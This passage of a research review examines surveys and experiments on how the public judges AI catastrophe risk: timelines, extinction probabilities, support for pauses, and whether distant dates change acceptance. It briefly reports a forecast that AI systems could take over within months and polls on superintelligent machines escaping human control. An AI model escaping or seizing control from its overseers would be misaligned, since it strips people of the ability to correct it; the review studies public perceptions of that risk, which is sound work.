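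This last explanation may not apply to AI. People can see floods and heatwaves on the news, but no AI system has killed most of humanity, so an AI catastrophe presumably feels more hypothetical than climate change. Campaigners would then have more room to make it feel closer, but they would probably also meet more disbelief, because they could not point to an early, smaller version of extinction the way climate campaigners point to a flood.

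### Personalised stories about distant risks

Making a far-off harm feel near seems to work better when people imagine the harm happening to themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a future they haven't experienced. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. The system then writes a personal opening, predicts how the imagined event would affect her and plans a plot. She continues the story herself, and when she pauses, the system suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore.

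The researchers ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 1,007 adults, one group wrote for about six minutes about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to grants that train specialists. Another group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the same writing system to imagine something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

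The second experiment, with 894 adults, had the same three-group design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Participants who used the system wrote about how the attack would disrupt an ordinary day, and the comparison story came from a NATO workshop. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between people who wrote a personal story about the risk and the other two groups.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
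| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt closeness | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

These effects on closeness are much larger than the effects most climate researchers have had on action. Writing a story mainly changed the minds of people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had almost nothing to do with them. It worked even on people who disliked AI. People who accepted more of the system's suggestions felt no closer to the issue than those who accepted few. Participants who wrote about satellites often said they had discovered how much they depended on them, for example when paying by card.

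But the same increase in closeness came with a clear change in attitudes only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding. The topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology more strongly predicted attitudes towards it. In the science experiment, personal stories changed the attitudes of people who said they knew little about the subject, but had almost no effect on other participants.

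This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the researchers changed the attitude questions between the two studies. They asked only two questions about science funding: how much American science had benefited the participant, and what share of federal spending should go to medical research. They asked seven about satellites, including how important the issue was to the participant personally. That question is close to asking how relevant the issue feels, so ratings should rise with closeness almost automatically. This overlap can't explain the whole difference, because people who wrote about satellites also became more willing to vote against candidates who cut security funding.

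Nobody knows which of the two subjects AI catastrophe would resemble. AI is constantly in the news, which suggests opinions about it are fairly settled. But most people have probably never considered what chance of extinction they would accept in return for cheaper medicines, and an opinion formed on the spot may be easy to change. If so, a personal story might considerably reduce acceptance among people who had barely thought about the risk.

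The experiments also provide little evidence about timing. To measure closeness, the researchers asked whether participants could imagine the harm and whether it seemed relevant to their lives, but not how soon it would happen. The stories described the harm as if it had already begun. These experiments changed how vividly people imagined a harm, whereas experiments on AI timelines change the forecast people are given. A participant who wrote about an AI catastrophe in 2067 as though it were happening to her today could feel that the harm was very close while still believing it was forty years away.

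A story about human extinction might also be less convincing than one about losing satellite navigation. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was already that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some participants also became so absorbed in their personal difficulties that they thought less about the policy. The method relies on people imagining how a problem would disrupt their daily lives, so they would have little to write about if the catastrophe killed nearly everyone.

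Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the writing task, so the effects may have faded within days. They also warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personally relevant. A participant who accepted less risk from AI after writing a story might have come to understand the danger properly, or the story might have made an unlikely danger seem more likely than it is.

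## When people expect AI catastrophe and how much risk they say they would accept

A respondent who reads that an AI system will fail "in forty years" already has some idea of when AI will become powerful. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 will find it absurd that developers don't switch the system on until 2064, and someone who thinks powerful AI will never arrive won't believe in the catastrophe at any date. Pollsters have often asked when AI will reach some level of ability, but rarely when it might do harm.

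### What the public expected from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, GovAI asked 2,000 American adults how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

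To compare these answers with those of AI researchers, GovAI fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2061, though for a stricter milestone at which machines beat all humans at all tasks.

GovAI doubted that the definitions explained the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot, it had asked other Americans about AI that could do tasks as well as an average human, and the median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. That sounds like an easier milestone, yet people gave it slightly lower probabilities. They may have been responding more to the years in the question than to the definition. Some people also say 50% to mean they have no idea.

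In mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the research group Sentience Institute asked Americans when they expected advanced AI to arrive. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in 2032. The Sentience Institute deliberately didn't define these terms, and respondents clearly didn't use them as specialists do, since they expected general AI three years before human-level AI. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT might reasonably have thought "general" meant a chatbot that could discuss anything.

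A 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden found almost the opposite (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025, *When Will AI Transform Society?*). About 72% said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who said it would then chose a date, and their median answer was 11 to 15 years. The study's abstract puts the Swedish forecast for general AI beyond 20 years, but only 5.4% of respondents chose that answer.

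The wording probably accounts for much of the difference from the American results. "All types of jobs" includes nursing and plumbing. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Wording that moved experts' estimates by 69 years presumably affects the Swedish public's answers too. The yes-or-no format also matters, because a Swede who thought the chance was 40% would have had to say it wouldn't happen, whereas GovAI would have recorded 40%.

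In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. This time respondents read long definitions first. The text also told them that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). That sentence could have led respondents to give earlier dates, although few seem to have believed it.

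| Survey | Milestone | Format | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Probability by three set years | 54% by 2028 (median) |
| US, 2023 | General AI, undefined | Date | 2 years (median) |
| US, 2023 | Superintelligence, undefined | Date | 5 years (median) |
| Sweden, 2024 | All types of jobs | Yes or no, then a date | 72% never, 13% within 10 years |
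| US, 2025 | Expert-level AI, defined at length | Choice of periods | 49% within 2 years |
| US, 2025 | Superhuman AI, defined at length | Choice of periods | 49% within 5 years |

### Forecasts in 2026

The American public expected powerful AI much sooner than experts did in 2018 and 2023, but in 2026, on more concrete questions, it expected progress later than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a panel gave in April and May. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) 2028. The public also thought that AI would manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed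 that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Anthropic found a similar gap in August, when it asked its own staff and the public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff but only 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. It also reports that working Americans expected AI to be able to do 28% of their job by 2030 on average, compared with 75% for the staff.

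So the same public can appear to have very short or fairly long timelines, depending on the question. People seem to give early dates for a grand but vague label such as "general intelligence", and later ones when they have to picture particular work, especially their own. Experts have also given earlier dates since 2018, which explains part of the reversal. A pollster who wants to know whether "three years" sounds early to respondents should ask when they expect the system in her question rather than AGI.

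Experts disagree with each other even more. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected the system in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

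The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. If the group is right, GovAI's respondents in 2018 were much closer than researchers at the time, whether or not they had good reasons for their answers.

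None of these forecasts gives a date for a catastrophe, but a rare statement by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano does. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about a possibility rather than a prediction, and Mowshowitz's round-up also includes many sceptics.

The Swedish survey is unusual in asking the public when, if ever, AI would lead to something close to a catastrophe, namely superintelligent machines beyond human control. About two-thirds said it never would. Only 9.5% expected it within ten years, while 57% expected major medical breakthroughs in that time. Most Swedes therefore expect the benefits of AI soon and the loss of control later or never. Without prompting, they already picture something like a system that developers build now and that fails late,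 which is the easiest kind to accept under every discounting formula.

But among Swedes who expected both developments, those who thought AI would do every job sooner also tended to think it would escape control sooner (a correlation of 0.70). If a pollster moves only the date of deployment, many respondents will probably assume the date of the harm moves with it.

### How likely people think extinction is

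More polls have asked how likely extinction is within a given period. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults. An estimated 9% thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The additional 13% don't necessarily expect a late catastrophe, because the 50-year period includes the first 10 years. A YouGov poll from the same spring set no time limit, and 44% of respondents called extinction very or somewhat likely.

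In June 2023, Rethink Priorities instead asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average estimate was 26%. This seems inconsistent at first with the organisation's previous survey, in which 66% called extinction "not at all likely".

Few people gave an answer close to the average. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said exactly zero. In an invented group of 100 people with roughly the same average, median and most common answer, 13 might answer 0%, 27 answer 1%, 20 answer 15%, 20 answer 40% and 20 answer 75%. The 20 people at 75% would contribute 15 of the 26 percentage points in the average, while 40 people would put the chance at 1% or less.

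The time window probably explains much of the remaining gap between 40% and 66%. Rethink Priorities doesn't say which period the 66% refers to, but the figure fits the ten-year question better. If the risk were constant, 15% by 2100 would mean only about 2% in the first ten years, and plenty of people would call 2% "not at all likely". People also answer differently in words than in numbers. Someone who would dismiss the idea in words may feel that "0" is too certain, and choose 5% or 10% to be safe. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not understand what the percentages imply.

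When a survey asks about a 1% risk, the spread of respondents' own estimates matters more than the average. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 40% will either take 1% as good news about this particular system or not believe it. Someone who thinks the chance is zero will assume the pollster is exaggerating. Neither is judging a 1% risk, and changing the date of the harm could shift their answers in different directions.

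### What people say they would tolerate

These surveys mostly measured support for developing, delaying or banning AI. None asked respondents for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, so the results allow only rough guesses about how much risk people would tolerate.

In a 2018 GovAI survey, 31% of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% were unsure. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Respondents' expectations of its effect correlated strongly with their support for developing it (0.69).

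By 2023, the Sentience Institute had found majority support for restricting AI: 63% supported banning general AI that is smarter than humans, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, and 69% supported a six-month pause. Some of this support reflects people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they did. When asked instead whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% would apparently have agreed with both statements. That isn't enough to overturn a majority of 71%, but it could matter a lot for the 63% who backed a ban.

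The Future of Life Institute survey came closer to asking about the conditions for acceptance. When asked how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever build it, and roughly another third said nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for the first two positions, and its questionnaire focused on risks. However, the questionnaire also listed benefits, and two-thirds of respondents agreed that ending scarcity was a good reason to build superhuman AI.

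Taken literally, these answers imply that almost two-thirds of Americans would refuse the system with a 1% chance of killing most people, because it would not be proven safe. The date of the catastrophe would then matter only to the remaining third.

People probably differ, though, in what they mean by "proven safe". One respondent may mean a chance of disaster below one in a million, and another that the company has passed some official tests. It is also easy to demand proof in a survey that doesn't mention what people would give up by waiting.

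Many of the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI may have reasons that have little to do with extinction. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in the same month, October 2025, and described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations. Even so, 26.5% agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. That share is close to 30%, which suggests that many people who would never allow superhuman AI object to AI in general. Fear of losing jobs is one likely reason. It was the most common fear, at 64%, in Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, according to The Decoder's *Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Postponing a catastrophe by 37 years would not reassure people who expect to lose their jobs soon.

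Some people, on the other hand, seem to tolerate a lot of risk. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 67% thought AI would do more good than harm or about as much of each. In its June poll, half put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. If both polls describe the same public, at least 17% of Americans held both views. They may think the benefits are worth the risk. More likely, they had everyday life in mind when answering the first question and films when answering the second.

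In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,110 members of the public rate short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. They found that perceived risk had half as much weight as perceived benefit in the public's overall judgment, and a third as much among AI experts. Most of the 71 statements were about things much milder than extinction, so these weights can't be used to work out a tolerable chance of catastrophe.

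Across the whole sample in the April poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely tended to favour a pause. This pattern did not hold between age groups, because older people thought extinction less likely than younger people did, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause.

### Whether acceptance fell as the dates came closer

Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown between 2023 and 2026, although it should have if nearer dates make people less willing to accept AI risk.

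| Date | Pollster | Proposal | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 | YouGov | Pause on some AI development, three wordings | 58–61% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Similar pause, more neutral wording | 51% |
| May–July 2023 | Sentience Institute | Six-month pause | 69% |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% |
| September 2026 | Politico | Pause in development | 48% |

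The 2023 results alone differ by 18 points, so differences in wording could easily hide a real change of five or even ten points. Figures on worry are no clearer. In YouGov's polls, 46% were concerned in 2023 that AI might end the human race, compared with 37% in March 2025. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned, but they were answering a broader question.

The wait the public expects may not have shortened either. In 2023 Americans thought general AI was two years away and superintelligence five. In 2025 about half thought expert-level AI was at most two years away and superhuman AI at most five. The definitions had changed, but the expected wait seems to have stayed the same, so the expected dates moved back by about two years. If acceptance depends on how far away the danger feels, an unchanged wait would lead us to expect flat support for a pause.

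Professional forecasts didn't move steadily either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who mostly brought their AGI dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. Most people probably never heard about these changes. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, while the public's estimate barely changed.

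The best evidence of a trend comes from older surveys that repeated the same questions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares Sentience Institute surveys of 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023. Over about 17 months, people became more opposed to building digital minds and expected sentient AI sooner. A timing effect would produce this pattern, but people also became more likely to see AI as having a mind and to feel threatened by it. Between the surveys, a Google engineer declared a chatbot sentient, ChatGPT became hugely popular and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Any of these could have increased opposition regardless of when people expected sentient AI.

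Repeating a poll every year with identical wording would remove some of these problems, but the main one would remain, because news that brings the expected date forward usually changes the expected risk as well. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 because AI was speeding up AI research, and in the same post they warned that companies were not on track to make such a system safe. A reader who believes them will expect both the danger and the benefits sooner, and will also think the danger more likely. If she turns against AI, the higher probability could be the only reason. Only experiments that assign dates at random can therefore show the effect of the date itself.

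## Experiments on the timing of AI harms

No experiment seems to have varied the date of an AI catastrophe and asked people whether they would accept the risk. At least one has varied the timing of a different harm, unemployment. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University randomly assigned Americans to be told that AI able to replace workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Other experiments on AI compare different harms or messages, so timing changes along with many other things.

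### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts gave different years for this. The fourth, a control group, received no timeline.

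Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They rated their worry about job loss and said whether they supported several policies, such as limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

This design varies the arrival time, and the harm presumably follows soon after, so it doesn't test a long lag between arrival and harm. Even so, all three discounting formulas give less weight to job losses in 2060 than in 2026, so if worry follows that weight, the 2060 group should have been the least worried.

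The university confusingly reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised this worry. Menon and Zhang state more clearly in their abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. The three forecasts together did increase it compared with the control group, but they did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

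These statements are compatible if the university compared each forecast with the control group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2026 and 2030 forecasts each raised worry by 0.08 standard deviations and the 2060 forecast raised it by 0.14. In groups of this size, a difference has to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant, so only the 2060 forecast would have a significant effect on its own. The average of the three effects, 0.10, would also be significant because it is based on three times as many people. But the 2060 group would be only 0.06 above the other two, which could easily be chance.

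In the experiment, reading a forecast made people a little more worried, but whether the forecast gave a near or distant year made no reliable difference.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

The year may really not matter, or the experiment may have been too small to show that it does. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two groups' averages (roughly how far chance tends to move it) is:

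√(1/610 + 1/610) = 0.057

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057 = 0.16

The experiment could therefore reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two dates. Timing effects in other fields tend to be smaller. The average effect is r = 0.07 (about 0.14 standard deviations) for messages about near and distant consequences, and r = 0.03 (about 0.06 standard deviations) for attempts to make climate change feel closer.

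| Comparison | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting 0.14 | Chance of detecting 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 with 2060 | 0.16 | 69% | 18% |
| 2026 and 2030 together with 2060 | 0.14 | 81% | 23% |
| All three dates together with no date | 0.13 | 85% | 25% |

If the date of job losses matters about as much as the date in a typical health message, a comparison of the 2026 and 2060 groups would miss the effect about three times in ten. If it matters as little as in the climate experiments, the comparison would miss the effect about four times in five, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 4,400 people per group. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics would make the experiment somewhat more sensitive, but probably not enough to change these figures much.

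Even if the 2026 and 2060 groups had given the same average answer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would have run from −0.11 to 0.11 standard deviations. For a policy that half the public supports, 0.11 standard deviations is between five and six percentage points, which could decide a referendum.

A large effect of discounting is much harder to reconcile with the results. Under the hyperbola that fitted the American answers about saving lives (k = 0.2), a harm two years away in March 2024 would have kept 71% of its weight and a harm 36 years away only 12%. If worry followed those weights, the 2060 group would have been about a sixth as worried as the 2026 group, but the actual difference was nowhere near that large. This is evidence against discounting only if people believed the dates they read.

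### Whether people believed the dates

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. In March 2024, the end of 2026 was less than three years away. Someone who thought it absurd that AI could replace nurses by then might have kept expecting it in 2045, despite what the text said. Her worry would then not show the effect of an earlier date, because the date she expected hadn't changed.

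UC Merced reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' estimates of when job losses would occur, although those who read about rapid AI development predicted automation somewhat sooner.

Disbelief could hide a fairly large effect. If only a third of the 2026 group believed the date, and the rest answered as the 2060 group did, then a 0.3 standard deviation increase in worry among believers would make the two groups differ by only 0.1 on average. The experiment would have had about a 40% chance of detecting that difference.

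However, the public was open to some short timelines. In 2023 the median American expected general AI, however they understood the term, within two years. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next five years. Of the 3,304 people in the control group, 66% expected it to fall. A person could expect fewer jobs and still reject the much stronger claim that AI would replace teachers and software engineers by 2030. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found expert forecasts, so disbelief is a plausible but unproven explanation.

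A near date for AI harms might surprise people less now. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) gives the result of a May 2026 poll in which 1,000 people were asked about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang's participants didn't answer these questions, so the figures can't show how far opinion has moved since their experiment. But they suggest that a forecast of job losses within a few years would no longer seem absurd to most Americans.

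Disbelief would probably be a bigger problem in a poll about catastrophe than in one about job losses. People have seen machines replace workers, and many have used a chatbot that can do part of their job, but an AI catastrophe has no such precedent. If people dismissed a forecast of job losses two years away, more would presumably dismiss a forecast that most people will be dead in three years.

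Unemployment is also a poor stand-in for extinction because unemployed people can retrain or receive government support, whereas nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. A later date also reduces people's personal stake in unemployment more than their stake in extinction. A woman who was 35 in 2024 will be 71 in 2060 and may well have retired, in which case AI could no longer take her job but could still kill her.

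Menon and Zhang also measured worry and policy support, not risk acceptance. Their question about limiting automation comes closest to measuring acceptance, since a person who supports limits is rejecting at least some automation. But the question didn't state a probability of harm, and people may want limits for reasons unrelated to when AI arrives.

### Why policy views did not move

Policy views may have stayed the same for reasons that have little to do with dates. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which raising awareness of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. If learning about the threat doesn't change these views, learning that it is near probably won't either.

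But in an experiment with 11,418 adults in the same three countries, Battiston and colleagues found that a different kind of message can change what people want from politicians. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, or no statement. The statements differed in their predicted economic effects and promised policies. The experiment didn't vary the date of these effects, so it can't show whether timing matters.

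In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or about 0.14 standard deviations. Battiston and colleagues could easily detect an effect of that size because each of their groups had more than 2,600 people. Menon and Zhang could have missed a policy effect this large, because a study with groups of 610, like theirs, would miss it about three times in ten.

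Battiston and colleagues used a stronger intervention, which makes the comparison imperfect. Their participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers in addition to predicting job losses, so some participants may have been responding to the promise.

When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar amounts whichever statement people had read. Similarly, Menon and Zhang found that worry rose when people read a forecast but didn't depend reliably on its date. In both experiments, simply bringing up the subject may have caused much of the increase.

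When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. The follow-up had fewer participants, and Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, but the result is a reason to doubt that one sentence about a date would have a lasting effect.

### Present harms compared with existential risk

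People tend to rate the present harms of AI as more likely than human extinction. The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

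In the third experiment, participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures: whether AI would cause or be capable of causing the outcome, how likely the outcome was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They rated existential risks well below immediate ones on the first two measures and about the same on the third.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was no longer significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, so the researchers found little support for the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from those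 harms.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. But none of the three measures includes a question about worry, and two mainly measure perceived probability.

Lower scores for extinction also wouldn't establish that people care less about it because it is further away. Suppose someone in 2024 thought there was a 30% chance that AI would destroy humanity in the 2040s but none before then. Asked about the next ten years, she should give extinction the lowest possible score and biased AI decisions, which were already happening, the highest, even if she doesn't discount future harms at all.

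The harms also differ in familiarity. Most people have read about deepfakes or know someone who fears for their job, but they know human extinction mainly from films and may find it implausible at any date. Isolating the effect of time would require comparing the same harm at two dates, which Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to do.

The similar impact ratings are surprising, since hardly anyone would say that misinformation is as bad as the death of everyone. This may be partly because the scale stopped at 10, so a person who gave misinformation an 8 could rate extinction only two points higher. Some participants may also have been thinking about effects on daily life, or may have found extinction too unreal to imagine. A scale like this can't measure how much worse people think extinction would be, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction they would accept.

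### Messages about extinction and messages about jobs

Campaigners have tested which AI risks would move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A respondent would see each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything highly and shows how strong each message is relative to the rest.

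Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group is an overstatement.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, but had already argued on psychological grounds that messages about it would fail, and they chose the messages for the test. This doesn't invalidate the result, but three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a single message can matter. One badly received message about an AI therapist, for example, considerably lowered the mental health theme's score.

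They attribute the poor result to threats that are "diffuse or long-term". But the messages described different threats, not the same threat at different dates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from other explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, although they also concern deaths on a huge scale, which few Americans have experienced. Perhaps respondents found the threat from such weapons more believable.

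Most of the team's own explanations also concern something other than timing. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. Their argument that people underestimate exponential growth does involve timing, because this mistake would make powerful AI seem further away than it is. They accept that the 1983 film The Day After roused the public about nuclear war, and they attribute this to living memory of bombed cities. That explanation relies on familiarity rather than timing, since a nuclear war in 1983 had no more definite date than an AI catastrophe has now.

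Mobilising people is also different from changing which risks they accept. A respondent might refuse any system with a 1% chance of killing most people and still find a message about her son's job a better reason to write to her representative. The method also doesn't measure how many people an extinction message would mobilise, because one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them are persuasive.

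People may not act on the choices they make in a survey. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% of the sample went to the website and signed.

### People who say "not yet"

Some people do raise timing unprompted as a reason for dismissing the risk. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes.

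The most common reason, given in 36% of explanations, was that other problems mattered more. In 23.4%, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6% they said that AI was not a threat yet. An explanation could fall under more than one theme, and 7.9% combined "not yet" with other priorities. One respondent wrote that environmental change would make humanity extinct "way way sooner" than AI could.

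That makes about 74 people who said "not yet", or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed. The true share who thought so may well be higher, because someone can think the danger is decades away and still want governments to prepare for it, and Moss and Sleegers didn't analyse comments from people who agreed with the statement or were undecided. The sample also wasn't representative of the US population, so 7% is only a rough guide.

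"Not yet" covers several different beliefs. One person forecast that the risk was "years, decades, if not a century off". Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close. A third remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. That person seems to give new warnings less credence because an earlier one failed, so the objection may be about probability as much as time.

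Many respondents saw no need to worry about AI causing extinction because it could not do so in 2023. Moss and Sleegers suggest that they may also assume, for instance, that AI won't become dangerous soon and that governments could respond quickly if it did. People who make these assumptions doubt that the catastrophe will happen, rather than caring less about it because it would happen later. Moss and Sleegers also warn that respondents may not know the real reasons for their views, and may have invented an explanation because the survey asked for one.

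The statement these people rejected was about priorities, so their answers don't show that they would let a company build a dangerous system. A respondent who wants governments to deal with climate change first might still say no to a 1% chance of extinction in forty years. She might also say yes because she assumes there will be time to stop the system later. Moss and Sleegers quote one person who might accept a distant risk for this reason. That person thought AI was more beneficial than harmful "at this current time" and would probably answer differently if that changed.

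## When a distant date is a good reason to accept a risk

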